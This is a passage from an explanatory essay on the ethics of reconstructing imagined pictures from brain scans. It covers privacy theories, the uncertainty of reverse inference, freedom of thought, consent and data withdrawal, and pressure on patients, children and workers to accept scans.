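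Susser and Cabrera would judge data by its setting, not its type. They use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it moves. A new technology that changes one of these gives cause for concern, and the next step is to ask whether the new flow harms the purposes of the setting. Suppose a volunteer lets a university scan them while they imagine things, and the university passes the scans to an insurer. The information and the person are the same, but the recipient and the terms are new, which could put people off volunteering for research.

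The theory arguably gives imagined pictures more protection than Susser and Cabrera draw from it. They say that no norms yet govern the circulation of brain data, so a new flow of it violates no established practice. But imagined pictures already have an old and widely shared norm. People learn what someone imagined only if that person tells them. Decoding without permission would break that norm in a clinic, a courtroom or a marketing laboratory.

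### Chandler's chain of inferences

The claim that brain data needs interpreting is easier to assess with the steps laid out, as Chandler does. Everyday mind-reading usually has two. Someone observes another person's behaviour and infers a mental state, and may then infer something further, such as whether a statement is true or what the person will do next. Brain data replaces the observation of behaviour with a longer series of steps. For an imagined picture, the full chain is roughly this:

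1. From the scanner's signal to blood flow, after heavy processing by software.
2. From blood flow to neural activity. The relationship is complex, and blood flow sometimes increases for other reasons.
3. From neural activity to the features of a picture, using a trained decoder.
4. From those features to a finished picture, with an image generator filling in detail.
5. From the finished picture to what the person imagined.
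6. From what the person imagined to a memory, wish or plan.

Chandler describes brain data in general, so the steps involving a picture are adapted from that account. An error at any step carries through to the end. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave the final step uncertain, because a man who pictures a stranger's kitchen may have been inside it, seen it in a film or made it up.

Reverse inference is one of two weaknesses that get particular attention. In a typical experiment, researchers put volunteers into a known mental state and record the brain activity that follows. Decoding infers the state from the activity, which is safe only if other states don't produce the same activity. A person who shows the same pattern as anxious volunteers is not necessarily anxious, just as someone who smiles is not necessarily amused, since people also smile under stress.

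Some researchers treat reverse inference as a problem of probability, and a made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a pattern appears in 80% of scans in which people imagine a knife and in 10% of scans in which they imagine something else. Let p be the share of all scans in which people imagine a knife. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone with the pattern is imagining a knife is

P(knife | pattern) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

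In an experiment where half the scans involve a knife, the decoder is right 89% of the time when it reports one. If only one scan in 50 involves a knife, the same decoder's knife reports are right only 14% of the time, because many more of the people scanned are imagining other things. Published imagery tests mostly ask volunteers to imagine items from a short list, so their accuracy does not carry over to a person who could be imagining anything. Chandler notes that decoders have done best on constrained tasks, such as telling apart a few classes of object, and that researchers hope richer data about more mental states will gradually reduce the problem.

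The other weakness is the step from group to individual. A pattern that holds on average for a group of volunteers may not fit a particular person, especially one who differs from the group in age or another way that affects the brain. Chandler points out that this problem disappears if researchers train and use a decoder on the same person, as in MIRAGE. It returns with cross-subject decoding, which relies on a model trained wholly or partly on other people. The decoders that require the least from a person therefore have this extra source of error.

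All this counts heavily against any claim that a scan gives direct access to the mind. It doesn't show that mental privacy is safe, since a long chain of inferences can be reliable if each step is, and an unreliable one can still do harm. Chandler says that mental privacy may be at risk if brain data really support conclusions about the mind, and also if people make decisions about someone because they believe the data do.

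### Diaries, search histories and scans

In a footnote, Susser and Cabrera suggest that if the mind is not confined to the brain, as some philosophers think, a phone's browser history might reveal more of it than certain brain data. Even if the mind is confined to the brain, a phone is currently a far better source of a person's secrets than decoded brain scans. A search history can reveal illness, debt and desire over many years, and a diary can contain names, dates and reasons in its owner's own words. MIRAGE needs many hours of scans from a willing person and still produces only a rough picture of something they were told to imagine.

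The gap in quantity might narrow as decoders improve, but in principle there is already a difference in kind as well. A diary or search history contains what someone decided to write down or look up, not a picture that crossed their mind and that they would never have put into words.

A survey gives some evidence of how the public ranks such information. In *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data*, Huang, Paul and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States to rate the sensitivity of 33 kinds of information from 1 (not at all sensitive) to 4 (very sensitive), and analysed 1,450 responses.

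| Kind of information | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Social security number | 3.86 |
| Phone conversations | 3.52 |
| Thoughts in one's mind | 3.44 |
| Text messages | 3.40 |
| Images in one's mind | 3.38 |
| Brainwaves | 3.17 |
| Genetic information | 3.14 |
| Online search history | 3.07 |
| Drowsiness | 2.95 |
| Political views | 2.50 |

Mental images ranked eighth, with 58% of respondents calling them very sensitive. That put them about level with text messages and clearly above search history. Respondents were more protective of the contents of their minds than of their brainwaves or alertness, and they rated several ordinary kinds of data higher than mental images. These answers do not suggest that people see brain data as one special category.

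The survey supports only a rough order. Huang and colleagues collected the answers in December 2017, before the current generation of image decoders. They discarded 1,126 of 2,576 responses, and people who had not finished high school made up under 3% of the sample, compared with about 15% of the population. The questions also didn't specify who would hold the information or why, which matters a great deal if privacy depends on context.

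A decoder that shows what a person is picturing at one moment would reveal their social security number only if it happened to be on their mind. A Duke University researcher who presented early results told The Transmitter that respondents had missed a connection, because anyone with access to the thoughts or images in a person's mind would have their social security number too. That would require a machine that could search everything the person knows.

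People who have already used neurotechnology may worry less. *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, a 2025 study, reports interviews with 16 patients and research participants. Eleven had few or no concerns about sharing neural data, as long as their privacy was protected and the data served research or care. One described emotions and thought processes as "a little more personal" but still reasonable to collect. People who had refused such devices or studies might have answered differently.

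### What people can and cannot guard

The most common reply to Susser and Cabrera is that people have less control over what a brain scan reveals than over other disclosures. They can lock a diary, choose their words and keep a straight face. Chandler calls shielding one's mental states from others a critical social skill, just like reading them. Everyday mind-reading may be acceptable partly because the other person has this defence. People have no comparable skill for hiding the blood flow in their visual cortex. *On Neurorights*, a 2021 article, explains that, for this reason, the right to mental privacy proposed by Ienca and Andorno would also cover brain data that is not under a person's voluntary control.

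Susser and Cabrera answer that much behaviour is habitual and unconscious, and that digital tracking is now so widespread that people can't control what it reveals either. They add that behaviour will be much harder to conceal than brain data unless brain-reading devices become as common as smartwatches.

Both sides have a point. The critics are right for now that people can control whether a recording exists, since staying out of an MRI scanner is far easier than avoiding online tracking. The reply is stronger when it comes to controlling what the recording contains. A person can keep something out of a diary by not writing it down. Someone in a scanner can try to think about something else, and Zhang and colleagues mention that a decoder for language failed when participants resisted, but trying not to picture something often brings it to mind. This weaker control matters most when someone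 enters the scanner for another reason, such as medical care, and doesn't expect anyone to decode what they imagine.

### An inference that looks like a photograph

Another reply is that a reconstruction, though an inference, doesn't look like one. If a classifier gives a 70% chance that someone is imagining a face, the uncertainty is plain, but a reconstruction is a finished picture with no sign of which details the generator supplied. Zhang and colleagues warn that people could mistake a picture that is merely typical of some category for what a person remembered or intended. The person scanned may find the picture hard to dispute, and Chandler raises the possibility that people who defer to interpretations of their own brain data will come to question their own perceptions.

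This harm differs from the exposure of a secret because the picture may be false. A ban on unauthorised scanning would not fully prevent it, because people could also misread a picture that someone had agreed to produce. Rules on presentation would address it more directly, for example by requiring anyone who shows a reconstruction to show several alternative outputs from the same scan. It is unclear how serious the danger is, because neither Chandler nor Zhang and colleagues tested how readily viewers trust such pictures.

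### Which arguments single out imagery

We can test whether an argument applies only to imagined pictures by replacing the decoded picture with other intimate information and seeing whether the argument still works. The argument from identity works nearly as well for a stolen diary. The argument from refuge works nearly as well for unspoken words, as does the argument that the content never left the person's mind. These are reasons to protect intimate information or unexpressed thought in general, so they give imagined pictures a strong but not unique claim to protection.

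If software inferred someone's secret fear from their eye movements, that person would lose about as much privacy as if it had used a brain scan. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) advises treating neurodata as highly sensitive, but it also warns about eye tracking, heart-rate monitoring and facial analysis, which can yield what UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, calls indirect neural data. In JMIR's *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, a 2025 news article, Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, says that any biometric data used to infer a person's mental state "deserves a higher level of protection".

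The ethical argument therefore supports protecting what is in the mind more than it supports protecting brain data as such. Guarding the scans still makes practical sense because reconstructing imagined pictures currently depends almost entirely on fMRI, and stored scans may reveal more as decoders improve. Whether a law should specify neural data or its uses is a separate question.

Susser and Cabrera fear that stressing what is distinctive about the brain will weaken the broader effort to strengthen privacy law, and Kamitani and colleagues worry that exaggerated reports of mind-reading could lead to premature regulation. Both risks are real, but neither justifies leaving imagined pictures unprotected. The law can strictly limit the decoding of unexpressed thought while also improving the rules for diaries, messages and search histories, which are already being leaked.

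Some imagined pictures also have a stronger claim to protection than others. The concerns most particular to imagery are that it often comes uninvited and that a reconstruction can pass for a photograph. When someone recalls a memorised photograph on cue in an experiment they agreed to, the first concern is slight and the second modest. Reconstructing a dream or an intrusive memory would raise both concerns fully, and would expose something the person may never have told anyone. Dreams and intrusive memories therefore have the strongest claim to protection, though researchers are furthest from being able to reconstruct them.

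## How could decoding affect a person's freedom to think?

A person can lose mental privacy and go on thinking as before. Suppose a hospital technician secretly decoded what a patient was imagining during a scan, looked at the picture and deleted it. The technician would have learned something private, but the patient would have no reason to think differently. A person's thinking can also change without any loss of privacy. If a company convinced its staff that a fake mind-reading headset was real, it would learn nothing about them, but some of them might start avoiding certain thoughts.

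Those staff would have lost some mental autonomy, which is a person's ability to think, imagine and decide without coercion or interference. Autonomy often depends on privacy, which concerns what others learn about a person. Marcello Ienca's *On Neurorights* cites the historian J. B. Bury, who wrote in the early twentieth century that nobody can stop a man from thinking what he likes as long as he conceals his thoughts. If Bury was right, a device that made concealment impossible would threaten autonomy as well as privacy.

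### What mental autonomy involves

In *The Autonomous Mind*, Simon McCarthy-Jones adopts the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's account of mental autonomy, which consists mainly of control over attention and over deliberate, goal-directed thought. McCarthy-Jones adds the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that thoughts and desires arise without being chosen, and that people act autonomously when they step back and ask whether a desire fits their values and goals.

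A woman who is thinking of leaving her husband might picture an empty flat, her children's faces and a life with someone else. Some of these images come to mind involuntarily, and she may reject most of them. Her autonomy lies in being able to consider them and decide which to take seriously. If a decoder showed her husband each picture as it formed, he would react to possibilities she had not yet weighed, and she might stop exploring them.

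### The human right to freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Lawyers distinguish the inner side of the right, which covers what people think and believe, from the outer side, which covers how they act on their beliefs. States may restrict the outer side, for example to protect public safety or the rights of others, but never the inner side. *General comment No. 22*, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 1993 to interpret the article, adds that nobody "can be compelled to reveal his thoughts".

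Shaheed (2021) explains in *Freedom of thought*, his report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, that this protection holds even in a public emergency. He traces its importance to the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, one of whom, René Cassin, called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights". A simpler reason for treating the inner and outer sides differently is that states restrict the outer side mainly to protect other people, and a thought that someone neither expresses nor acts on does others no harm.

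Governments have also given up little by protecting freedom of thought absolutely. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* (Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the law has always assumed that nobody could directly reveal or alter another person's thoughts. A working decoder would give police and security agencies something to gain from an exception, so governments might try to narrow the right just when people began to need it.

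The effect of decoding on freedom of thought could depend on the definition of "thought", which international law leaves open. Shaheed reports that Nita Farahany limits the word to mental products with "rich" or "substantive" content, which excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. The European Court of Human Rights has said that the equivalent European right covers only views with a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A daydream about a stranger's kitchen would probably fail that test. Ligthart and colleagues note that other scholars would include dreams, emotions and trivial thoughts such as which film to watch. Shaheed lists fantasies among the things for which states must never punish anyone.

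The broader reading of the right to freedom of thought makes more sense for imagery, because people often picture a choice before they have any view about it. A right that protected only finished opinions would leave out much of the thinking that produces them. But courts have barely addressed this question. Shaheed found that, with one possible exception, the Human Rights Committee had decided claims about freedom of thought under other rights.

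### What cognitive liberty adds

Cognitive liberty is a broader idea that its advocates developed with neurotechnology in mind. In the early 2000s Wrye Sententia defined it as a right to control one's own consciousness and "electrochemical thought process". The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz takes it to mean that people may use neurotechnologies to change their mental states and that nobody may force them to do so. Ienca and Andorno stress that it protects thought before any speech, writing or behaviour. In her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*, Farahany uses the term for self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, which includes mental privacy and freedom of thought.

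Cognitive liberty would mainly add a freedom to use the technology. Freedom of thought mostly restricts what states may do, while cognitive liberty would also support someone who wanted a decoder, which matters a great deal to a person who cannot speak without one. Whether cognitive liberty needs to be a separate legal right is part of the wider dispute over neurorights. Ienca acknowledges that developing freedom of thought, which is already in the treaties, would be simpler.

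### Whether reading a thought changes it

A sceptic could deny that decoding threatens autonomy, because an fMRI scanner records blood flow and leaves the person's thoughts as they were. On this view, decoding can violate privacy, but only a device that alters the brain can violate freedom of thought. Ligthart and colleagues mention some legal support for this view in a Council of Europe handbook, which describes the most basic aim of the right to inner freedom of thought as preventing states from indoctrinating people. That suggests the right matters most for technologies that intervene in the mind.

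The sceptic's objection holds for the technician who deletes the picture, but it is weaker for imagery than for most mental content, because today's decoders need the person to imagine the picture. Anyone who forced a prisoner through a test like MIRAGE's, which has people picture set items on cue, would dictate what the prisoner imagined. Ligthart and colleagues raise a similar possibility about memory detection, which may force people to remember by requiring them to attend to a picture.

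Decoding can also change thought indirectly, through what people expect to happen afterwards, but it is less clear that this violates the right to freedom of thought. *Enslaving Minds*, a 2025 paper on mental vulnerabilities, explains that because the right is absolute, the law needs some way to tell prohibited influences from permitted ones. A court cannot excuse a violation as proportionate. The Covenant's drafters excluded moral and intellectual persuasion from the prohibition, and Shaheed thinks that judges would have to decide case by case where persuasion becomes coercion. A general worry that decoders might one day exist is probably too remote to count as a violation, even if it makes some people more guarded. The case is much stronger when an employer actually uses a decoder on its staff.

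### Avoiding certain thoughts

People may avoid some thoughts if they expect others to read them. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024), a review of devices that turn brain activity into speech, gives the example of patients deciding about treatment, who need to reflect on their fears, wishes and possible futures. If the device might reveal these thoughts, patients may not feel free to consider some of the options. The review offers no data on whether this happens.

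The evidence that people censor themselves under observation comes from other settings, mainly online surveillance. In a study published in 2016, the legal scholar Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on topics such as al-Qaeda and car bombs fell after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of surveillance by the US government. The timing suggests that some readers were afraid of being watched, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The study also measured what people looked up, not what they thought. McCarthy-Jones would give that distinction less weight because he argues that internet searches have become part of thinking.

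None of this evidence comes from brain scanning, which may affect people differently. Avoiding a web page is easy, but mental images are hard to suppress. People who believed that a scanner could show theirs might try to keep them out, fail, and spend their effort monitoring themselves, which would still reduce their control over their attention. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group of volunteers that a decoder was running and comparing what the two halves imagined. However, they would have to rely on the volunteers' own reports, which the same fear might distort.

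### Pressure to accept a scan

Someone can also lose autonomy before a scan begins, if they are not free to refuse it. Shaheed notes that international law has no single definition of coercion, but that the Human Rights Committee has applied the term both to threats of violence and to restrictions on education, medical care or employment that push people to change their beliefs. By analogy, an employer who promoted only staff who agreed to a scan would come close to coercion, even if they all consented in writing.

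The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) recommends reinforcing the right to refuse neurotechnology as an essential part of freedom of thought. The committee considers brain monitoring at work hardly ever justified, even for safety, and describes "brain-reading" of detained people as "clearly a form of prohibited pressure". It also warns that parents may impose devices on children, hoping to make them cleverer.

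A right to refuse a brain scan gives little protection if people draw conclusions from a refusal. Shaheed suggests that the right not to reveal one's thoughts arguably includes a right to stay silent without explaining why. If this applied to scans, a suspect's refusal could not count as a sign of guilt, and an employer could not ask a worker to explain a refusal.

A serious counterargument is that courts already require witnesses to remember events and report them truthfully. Ligthart and colleagues ask why compelled memory detection should be any different, and they offer two possible answers. Forcing someone to react to a picture at a set moment may intrude on their thinking more than questioning does. A scan also collects information unrelated to the question, and later analysis might reveal more of it, which is not normally possible with a witness's statement. One could add that a witness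 may be punished for lying or staying silent, but the words that reach the court are still the witness's own. A decoder would replace those words with someone else's interpretation.

These fears are mostly about the future. Ligthart and colleagues found that forensic brain-reading had typically been done with the person's consent, and imagery decoders still need hours of cooperation. What would make consent to decoding valid is a separate question, and it is harder to answer for patients who cannot speak.

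### When the decoder contradicts the person

If a man says he was picturing a lighthouse, a listener may suspect him of lying but has no better source than his word. A decoder would provide a competing account. If it produced a picture of a burning house, the man could deny that he had imagined one, but he would have no outside record to prove the decoder wrong.

Both accounts could be correct. The brain seems to judge whether an experience is real or imagined partly by how strong the signal is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some content may be strong enough for a classifier to detect but too weak for the person to experience. The decoder might then be right about the man's brain activity while he is right that he didn't see a burning house in his mind.

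When a decoder disagrees with a person's sincere report of what they imagined, there is good reason to let the report prevail, because it is more direct evidence. A mental image is an experience, so a brain signal that produced no experience is not a mental image. People can forget a dream, lie about what they imagined, or mistake very vivid imagery for seeing. But a decoder can't settle such cases, because researchers train and test it against what volunteers were asked to see or imagine.

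Freedom of thought offers some protection. Shaheed writes that punishing people for their thoughts may violate the right even if those thoughts were identified incorrectly. The man with the lighthouse would not have to prove the decoder wrong, because the state could not punish him for picturing a burning house even if he had done so. But prosecutors could get around this protection by presenting the picture as evidence of an act, such as arson, rather than as the offence itself. The right also does little to protect him from a spouse or friend who believes the decoder's result.

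The error could be especially harmful to people who can't dispute it. Zhang and colleagues consider the use of imagery decoding to assess unresponsive patients. Doctors could take a convincing picture that came mostly from the generative prior as a sign of awareness, or a failed reconstruction as a sign of its absence.

People might also come to believe the decoder over themselves. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues raise the theoretical possibility that someone might accept a slightly wrong sentence from their device and then decide that they agree with it. A person with a faint mental image might be even more open to this after seeing a sharp reconstruction, because they would have little detail to compare it with. Nobody seems to have tested this with decoded pictures.

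### Restoring expression

Decoding would increase some people's autonomy. A brainstem stroke or a disease such as ALS can cause locked-in syndrome, which removes voluntary muscle control but leaves thinking intact. People with the condition can answer questions by blinking or use eye trackers, but both methods are slow, and many people with late-stage ALS cannot use eye trackers. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues cite studies in which patients report a relatively good and stable quality of life, and in which communicating with family and caregivers is critical to maintaining it.

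A speech brain-computer interface (speech BCI) records activity from the brain area that controls the muscles of speech while a person tries to talk, and converts it into text or a synthetic voice. Two devices reported in 2023 reached 62 and 78 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong, and later devices have made far fewer errors. A ban on decoding thoughts would prevent people from using these devices to talk. The Advisory Committee therefore holds that states must give people with disabilities access to assistive technology, and that nobody may force them to use it.

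Decoding imagined pictures has not yet brought comparable benefits. Zhang and colleagues found one real-time demonstration, published in 2010, in which patients with electrodes implanted in the brain chose among only four options. A person who could not speak might one day use imagery to show what hurts or where they want to go, but existing decoders would do this poorly because they process brain recordings afterward and average many attempts. Zhang and colleagues add that a picture invented largely by the generator could mislead a user who relied on it.

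### What a person means to share

The debate about speech devices helps distinguish content a person means to share from content a device merely picks up. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues divide user control into two kinds. Executory control is control over whether the device speaks and what it says, so a user who loses it may have something private revealed. Guidance control is control over how the device says it, including adjustments along the way, and losing it may distort the user's message.

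A device can go wrong without malice. The brain area it records from is also active when the user listens to someone else, so it may pick up words the user has only heard. Its language model also fills gaps in a noisy signal with likely words. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues list four kinds of speech that might escape involuntarily, and each has a plausible counterpart in imagery:

| What comes out | Speech | Imagined picture |
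|---|---|---|
| Something the person never meant to share | A private thought | A sexual fantasy |
| Something they were not ready to share | A sentence they were rehearsing | A half-formed design |
| Something they meant to share, but wrongly expressed | The wrong word | A surfer in place of a fisherman |
| Something they did not mean to think at all | Mind-wandering | An intrusive memory |

Designers can reduce these errors by giving users a separate signal for starting and stopping the decoder. Attempted hand movements work well because a device can reliably tell them apart from attempted speech. Another proposal is to have users picture a striking image as the trigger. Users could also read or hear a draft before the device releases it, which gives them firm control but makes conversation slow and halting. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest letting people switch settings, so they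 could speak quickly while getting dressed and more carefully when discussing a medical procedure.

Imagery would probably need such a switch even more than speech does. Trying to speak produces somewhat different brain activity from silent thought, which helps a speech device distinguish what the user wants to say. Imagery has no obvious equivalent, because imagining a beach in order to show it to someone may produce much the same activity as daydreaming about one. In current experiments, the cue that tells volunteers when to imagine acts as the switch, and the researchers control it. An assistive device would need to give that control to the user, and to let the user see and reject a picture before anyone else saw it.

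## What would count as valid consent to having imagery decoded?

A switch lets the user of an assistive device choose when a decoder runs, but that person must first agree to decoding. In medicine and research ethics, consent is usually valid only if the person has the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely, and can change their mind later. Current experiments on volunteers seem to meet most of these conditions, but imagery decoding makes all of them harder to meet.

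### Agreeing to something nobody can list

Volunteers don't know in advance what will come to mind during an hour in a scanner, so nobody can list it for them, whereas a doctor can tell a patient what a blood test will measure.

People also agree to psychotherapy without knowing what they will end up talking about. But a patient can still decide whether to say each sentence, while a person in a scanner doesn't have that control over what is decoded.

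Researchers can reduce the problem by limiting the task. Shen and colleagues told the AVID participants to imagine only what the recording described and not to recall personal experiences. Participants who accept those instructions know roughly what the decoder is for, and any private image they form is accidental. Researchers could not limit a study of dreams or daydreams in this way.

Researchers could also let volunteers see the results first. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs a picture about 10 seconds after a person looks at it, starting as early as their second visit. If a similar system worked for imagery, volunteers could check each reconstruction and delete it before researchers saw it. This would give them back some of the control that people have in conversation, although deleting a picture would not delete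 the scan it came from.

Better decoders may later extract more from a scan, and researchers cannot specify in a consent form what that will be. They can use the form to warn volunteers that this may happen and to rule out particular uses in advance.

### Understanding and free choice

Volunteers may overestimate or underestimate what a decoder can do. Someone who has read headlines about mind-reading may refuse a harmless study, while someone who has seen a few poor reconstructions may think their scans will never reveal anything. Few people would guess that a reconstruction can show something they never imagined. Researchers could show volunteers good, typical and failed reconstructions and ask them to explain in their own words why the details might be wrong.

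Researchers also withhold some information on purpose. AVID participants did not know the specific hypotheses, and those in the Natural Scenes Dataset did not know its design. Psychologists routinely do this because people who know a theory may change their behaviour to suit it. Withholding these details seems compatible with valid consent as long as volunteers know that researchers will try to reconstruct what they imagine.

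Research participants often rely on trust when they don't fully understand what they are agreeing to. According to *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, people often take part to help science and future patients, but not all of them have the expertise to understand how others might later use their data.

Payment probably did not invalidate consent in these studies. Allen et al. paid participants $30 an hour plus performance bonuses, or about $1,200 before bonuses for 40 hours of scanning. The AVID team paid 100 yuan an hour. Rewarding people for especially decodable images would be more worrying, because it could encourage them to picture something vivid and personal.

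Volunteers can also refuse informally during a scan by no longer imagining what the researchers ask for. It is unclear whether this would protect them against better decoders.

### From seen pictures to imagined ones

Suppose a woman agrees to a study of how her brain responds to photographs. Researchers train a decoder on her scans, and another team later uses it to reconstruct what she imagines. The history of the Natural Scenes Dataset is close to this case, with one important difference.

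The dataset's creators at the University of Minnesota interviewed interested people by phone to explain the study and discuss the long commitment. They invited 14 people to a trial scan and chose eight. All gave written consent. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* dates the university ethics board's approval to 3 August 2018. Allen et al. do not describe what the consent form said about reuse, decoding or imagery.

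Zhang and colleagues describe the participants' agreement as consent to a perception experiment. They suggest that future consent forms could state whether researchers may apply the resulting models to imagined content. That improvement would take only one extra sentence and a box to tick.

Unlike the woman in the example, the eight participants returned for an imagery session after the main experiment, so nobody secretly decoded their imagination while they thought they were only looking at photographs. It is less clear whether they knew that software would try to draw what they imagined. Nobody could have described MIRAGE to them in 2018, because it relies on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. But researchers had already reconstructed simple imagined patterns by 2018, so a general warning was possible.

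Any wrong done to these participants seems small, because the decoders recovered rough versions of pictures, shapes and words that the researchers had supplied. The resting-state scans in the same dataset raise a harder problem. Allen et al. recorded an average of two hours of these scans per person, in which people lie in the scanner without a task and their minds wander. Nobody has reconstructed a daydream from such a scan, but if a decoder ever could, many laboratories would already have the data. Consent to picture a banana on cue would not cover reconstructing a person's daydreams years later.

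The dataset's rules offer little protection against this. Anyone who downloads it must accept the Center for Magnetic Resonance Research's *Terms and Conditions*, which limit use to research and education. Users promise not to sell the data, pass it on, or try to retrieve protected health information about the participants. None of the eleven conditions mentions decoding or imagery, and an imagined picture of a beach isn't obviously health information.

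The case also involves two kinds of consent, one from the people whose scans train a model and one from the person whose imagery it decodes. In MIRAGE these were the same people. If researchers apply a model to someone else, that person's consent matters most, since the picture is theirs. The people who supplied the training data lose no privacy, but they may still object to how the model is used. A volunteer who wanted to help paralysed patients might be appalled to find that their scans had improved an interrogation tool.

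This problem grows as researchers build brain foundation models, large general models trained on many datasets and then adapted to new tasks. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that developers can train them on decades of public data collected under very different terms. Some terms prohibit malicious use or attempts to identify participants, while others broadly permit "future research on health and disease". A developer who pools such datasets may be unable to say what the participants collectively agreed to.

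### What withdrawal can undo

Participants can easily stop a scan, but getting their data back is much harder. The AVID participants held a ball that they could squeeze at any time, and they could leave the study without penalty. Shen and colleagues told participants that they would anonymise the data and share it publicly, and released it under an irrevocable Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose, including a commercial one, as long as they give credit.

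The AVID documentation also lists uses the dataset is not meant for, such as identifying participants, profiling individuals, or making claims about private mental content beyond the task. These limits are sensible, but the licence does not make them binding.

The Natural Scenes Dataset is more restrictive. Because users must accept its terms, the university could in principle ask them all to delete one person's scans, though the terms do not require users to comply. Decoder developers also host some files derived from the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, for people who have accepted the dataset's terms.

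Deleting scans does not remove their influence from a model that researchers have already trained on them. How hard this is to fix depends on the model. MIRAGE has a separate regression for each volunteer, so the team could simply delete one person's. If a ridge regression is trained on several people together, researchers can still remove one person exactly, provided they have first converted everyone's scans to a common set of voxels. Leaving aside the constants, the weights are

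w = (A + λI)⁻¹B

where A is the sum of XᵀX over all participants, B is the sum of Xᵀy over all participants, and X and y are one participant's scans and picture features. To remove someone, researchers subtract that person's XᵀX from A and Xᵀy from B, and then recalculate w. If λ and the conversion to common voxels did not depend on that person's data, the result is exactly the model they would have obtained without it.

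Neural networks generally have no such shortcut. Researchers must either retrain the network without the person's data or use approximate methods, and it is hard to prove that these have removed everything.

A person who withdraws has a particular reason to want the decoder trained on their scans deleted. Anyone who has it could try to use it on that person's later scans without collecting another 40 hours of training data. In that respect, the trained weights may be more sensitive than the old scans.

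*A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models trained on magnetic recordings of brain activity, calls for ways to withdraw "where feasible" and recommends checking whether each new use fits the original consent. That limit on withdrawal is realistic, but it means little to volunteers unless researchers tell them beforehand when withdrawal will no longer be possible. A consent form could promise that the team will delete its own copies and models whenever a volunteer asks, and say that it cannot recall copies held by others. Researchers could make a stronger promise if they kept the scans on their own servers and let outside teams run their software there.

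### Children

Ethics boards normally require a parent's permission for research on children and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. Decoding imagery complicates this because the parent may be the person the child least wants to see their mental pictures.

*Neurotechnologies under the Eye of Bioethics* (Vidal, 2022) describes trials in Chinese primary schools where pupils wore headsets that measured their attention. Teachers could see the results during the lesson, and parents received a report afterwards. The headsets could not show what a child was imagining, but the data went to adults with power over the child.

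Parental permission should therefore not include a right to see what the decoder produces. If the scan has no medical purpose, a child's refusal should be final. Scans may be kept after participants become adults, so researchers should ask for their consent again at that point and delete the data of those who say no.

### Patients who may be aware but cannot respond

Some patients with severe brain injuries are awake but show few or no signs of awareness. Kolisnyk, Rankaduwa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness* that these patients may have mental abilities that their behaviour doesn't show, and they see reconstruction as the next critical step for them. Kneeland and colleagues cite an estimate that 15% to 20% of unresponsive patients may have some undetected consciousness. They add that 70% of brain-injury patients who die in hospital die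 after doctors withdraw life support.

These patients cannot consent in the usual way, so someone else, usually a relative, decides for them. That person should choose what the patient would have wanted or, if nobody knows, what is best for the patient. Refusing protects the patient's privacy but can also harm them, because they may badly want to be heard and their life may depend on it.

A test can be useful without reconstructing whatever a person imagines. In 2010 Martin Monti, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked 54 patients with disorders of consciousness to imagine playing tennis or moving around a familiar place, two tasks that activate different parts of the brain. Five could do it on request, and one of them used the two tasks to answer yes-or-no questions.

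Doctors could therefore ask for consent in stages. A relative could agree to the test for awareness, and doctors could then ask a patient who passed it about anything further. The answers would contain errors, but repeating each question would reduce them. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers to the same question is right about 94% of the time. Doctors could also check whether the patient had understood by asking factual questions about the procedure. A patient who was guessing would get six yes-or-no questions all right one time in 64.

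The narrow test is also preferable because the patient takes part in it deliberately. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) argue that it matters ethically whether a decoded signal carries an intention to communicate. The commentary *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* explains that the brain's signals for meaning are active whether or not a person wants to communicate. A patient who imagines tennis to say yes is communicating, but an open-ended reconstruction could show anything that happened to be on their mind.

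Proxy consent therefore justifies a yes-or-no test much more easily than a general attempt to reconstruct what a patient imagines, which would expose more and, with current decoders, probably help less. The hardest cases are patients who don't respond to the test. They may be unaware, or aware but unable to follow the instructions. A relative might reasonably allow further attempts to reach them, as long as doctors treat any picture as very weak evidence and do not share it among the family.

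People with dementia are in a different position because they can often state their wishes early in the illness. *Informed consent in dementia research* notes that many people affected by dementia feel positive about secondary use of their data. It also points out how hard it is to explain AI with no direct connection to the original study, such as a tool someone later builds using a participant's brain scan. A person could record in advance whether they would accept imagery decoding, for what purpose, and who could see the results.

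### Work, custody and the armed forces

Vidal also describes factories in China, including one in Hangzhou, where 40,000 workers wore headsets that monitored their concentration. Managers moved distracted or stressed workers to other tasks.

Workers can feel pressure to agree to a scan even if nobody threatens them. Suppose something goes missing at a company of 100 people, and the owner invites staff to take a voluntary brain scan. People with nothing to hide might agree first. As the remaining group shrinks, each refusal looks more suspicious, until people who object on principle agree as well. Checking each person's consent would not solve this, because the last people to sign did not agree freely but their signatures look as voluntary as the others. The law would have to stop employers from asking, or from learning who had refused.

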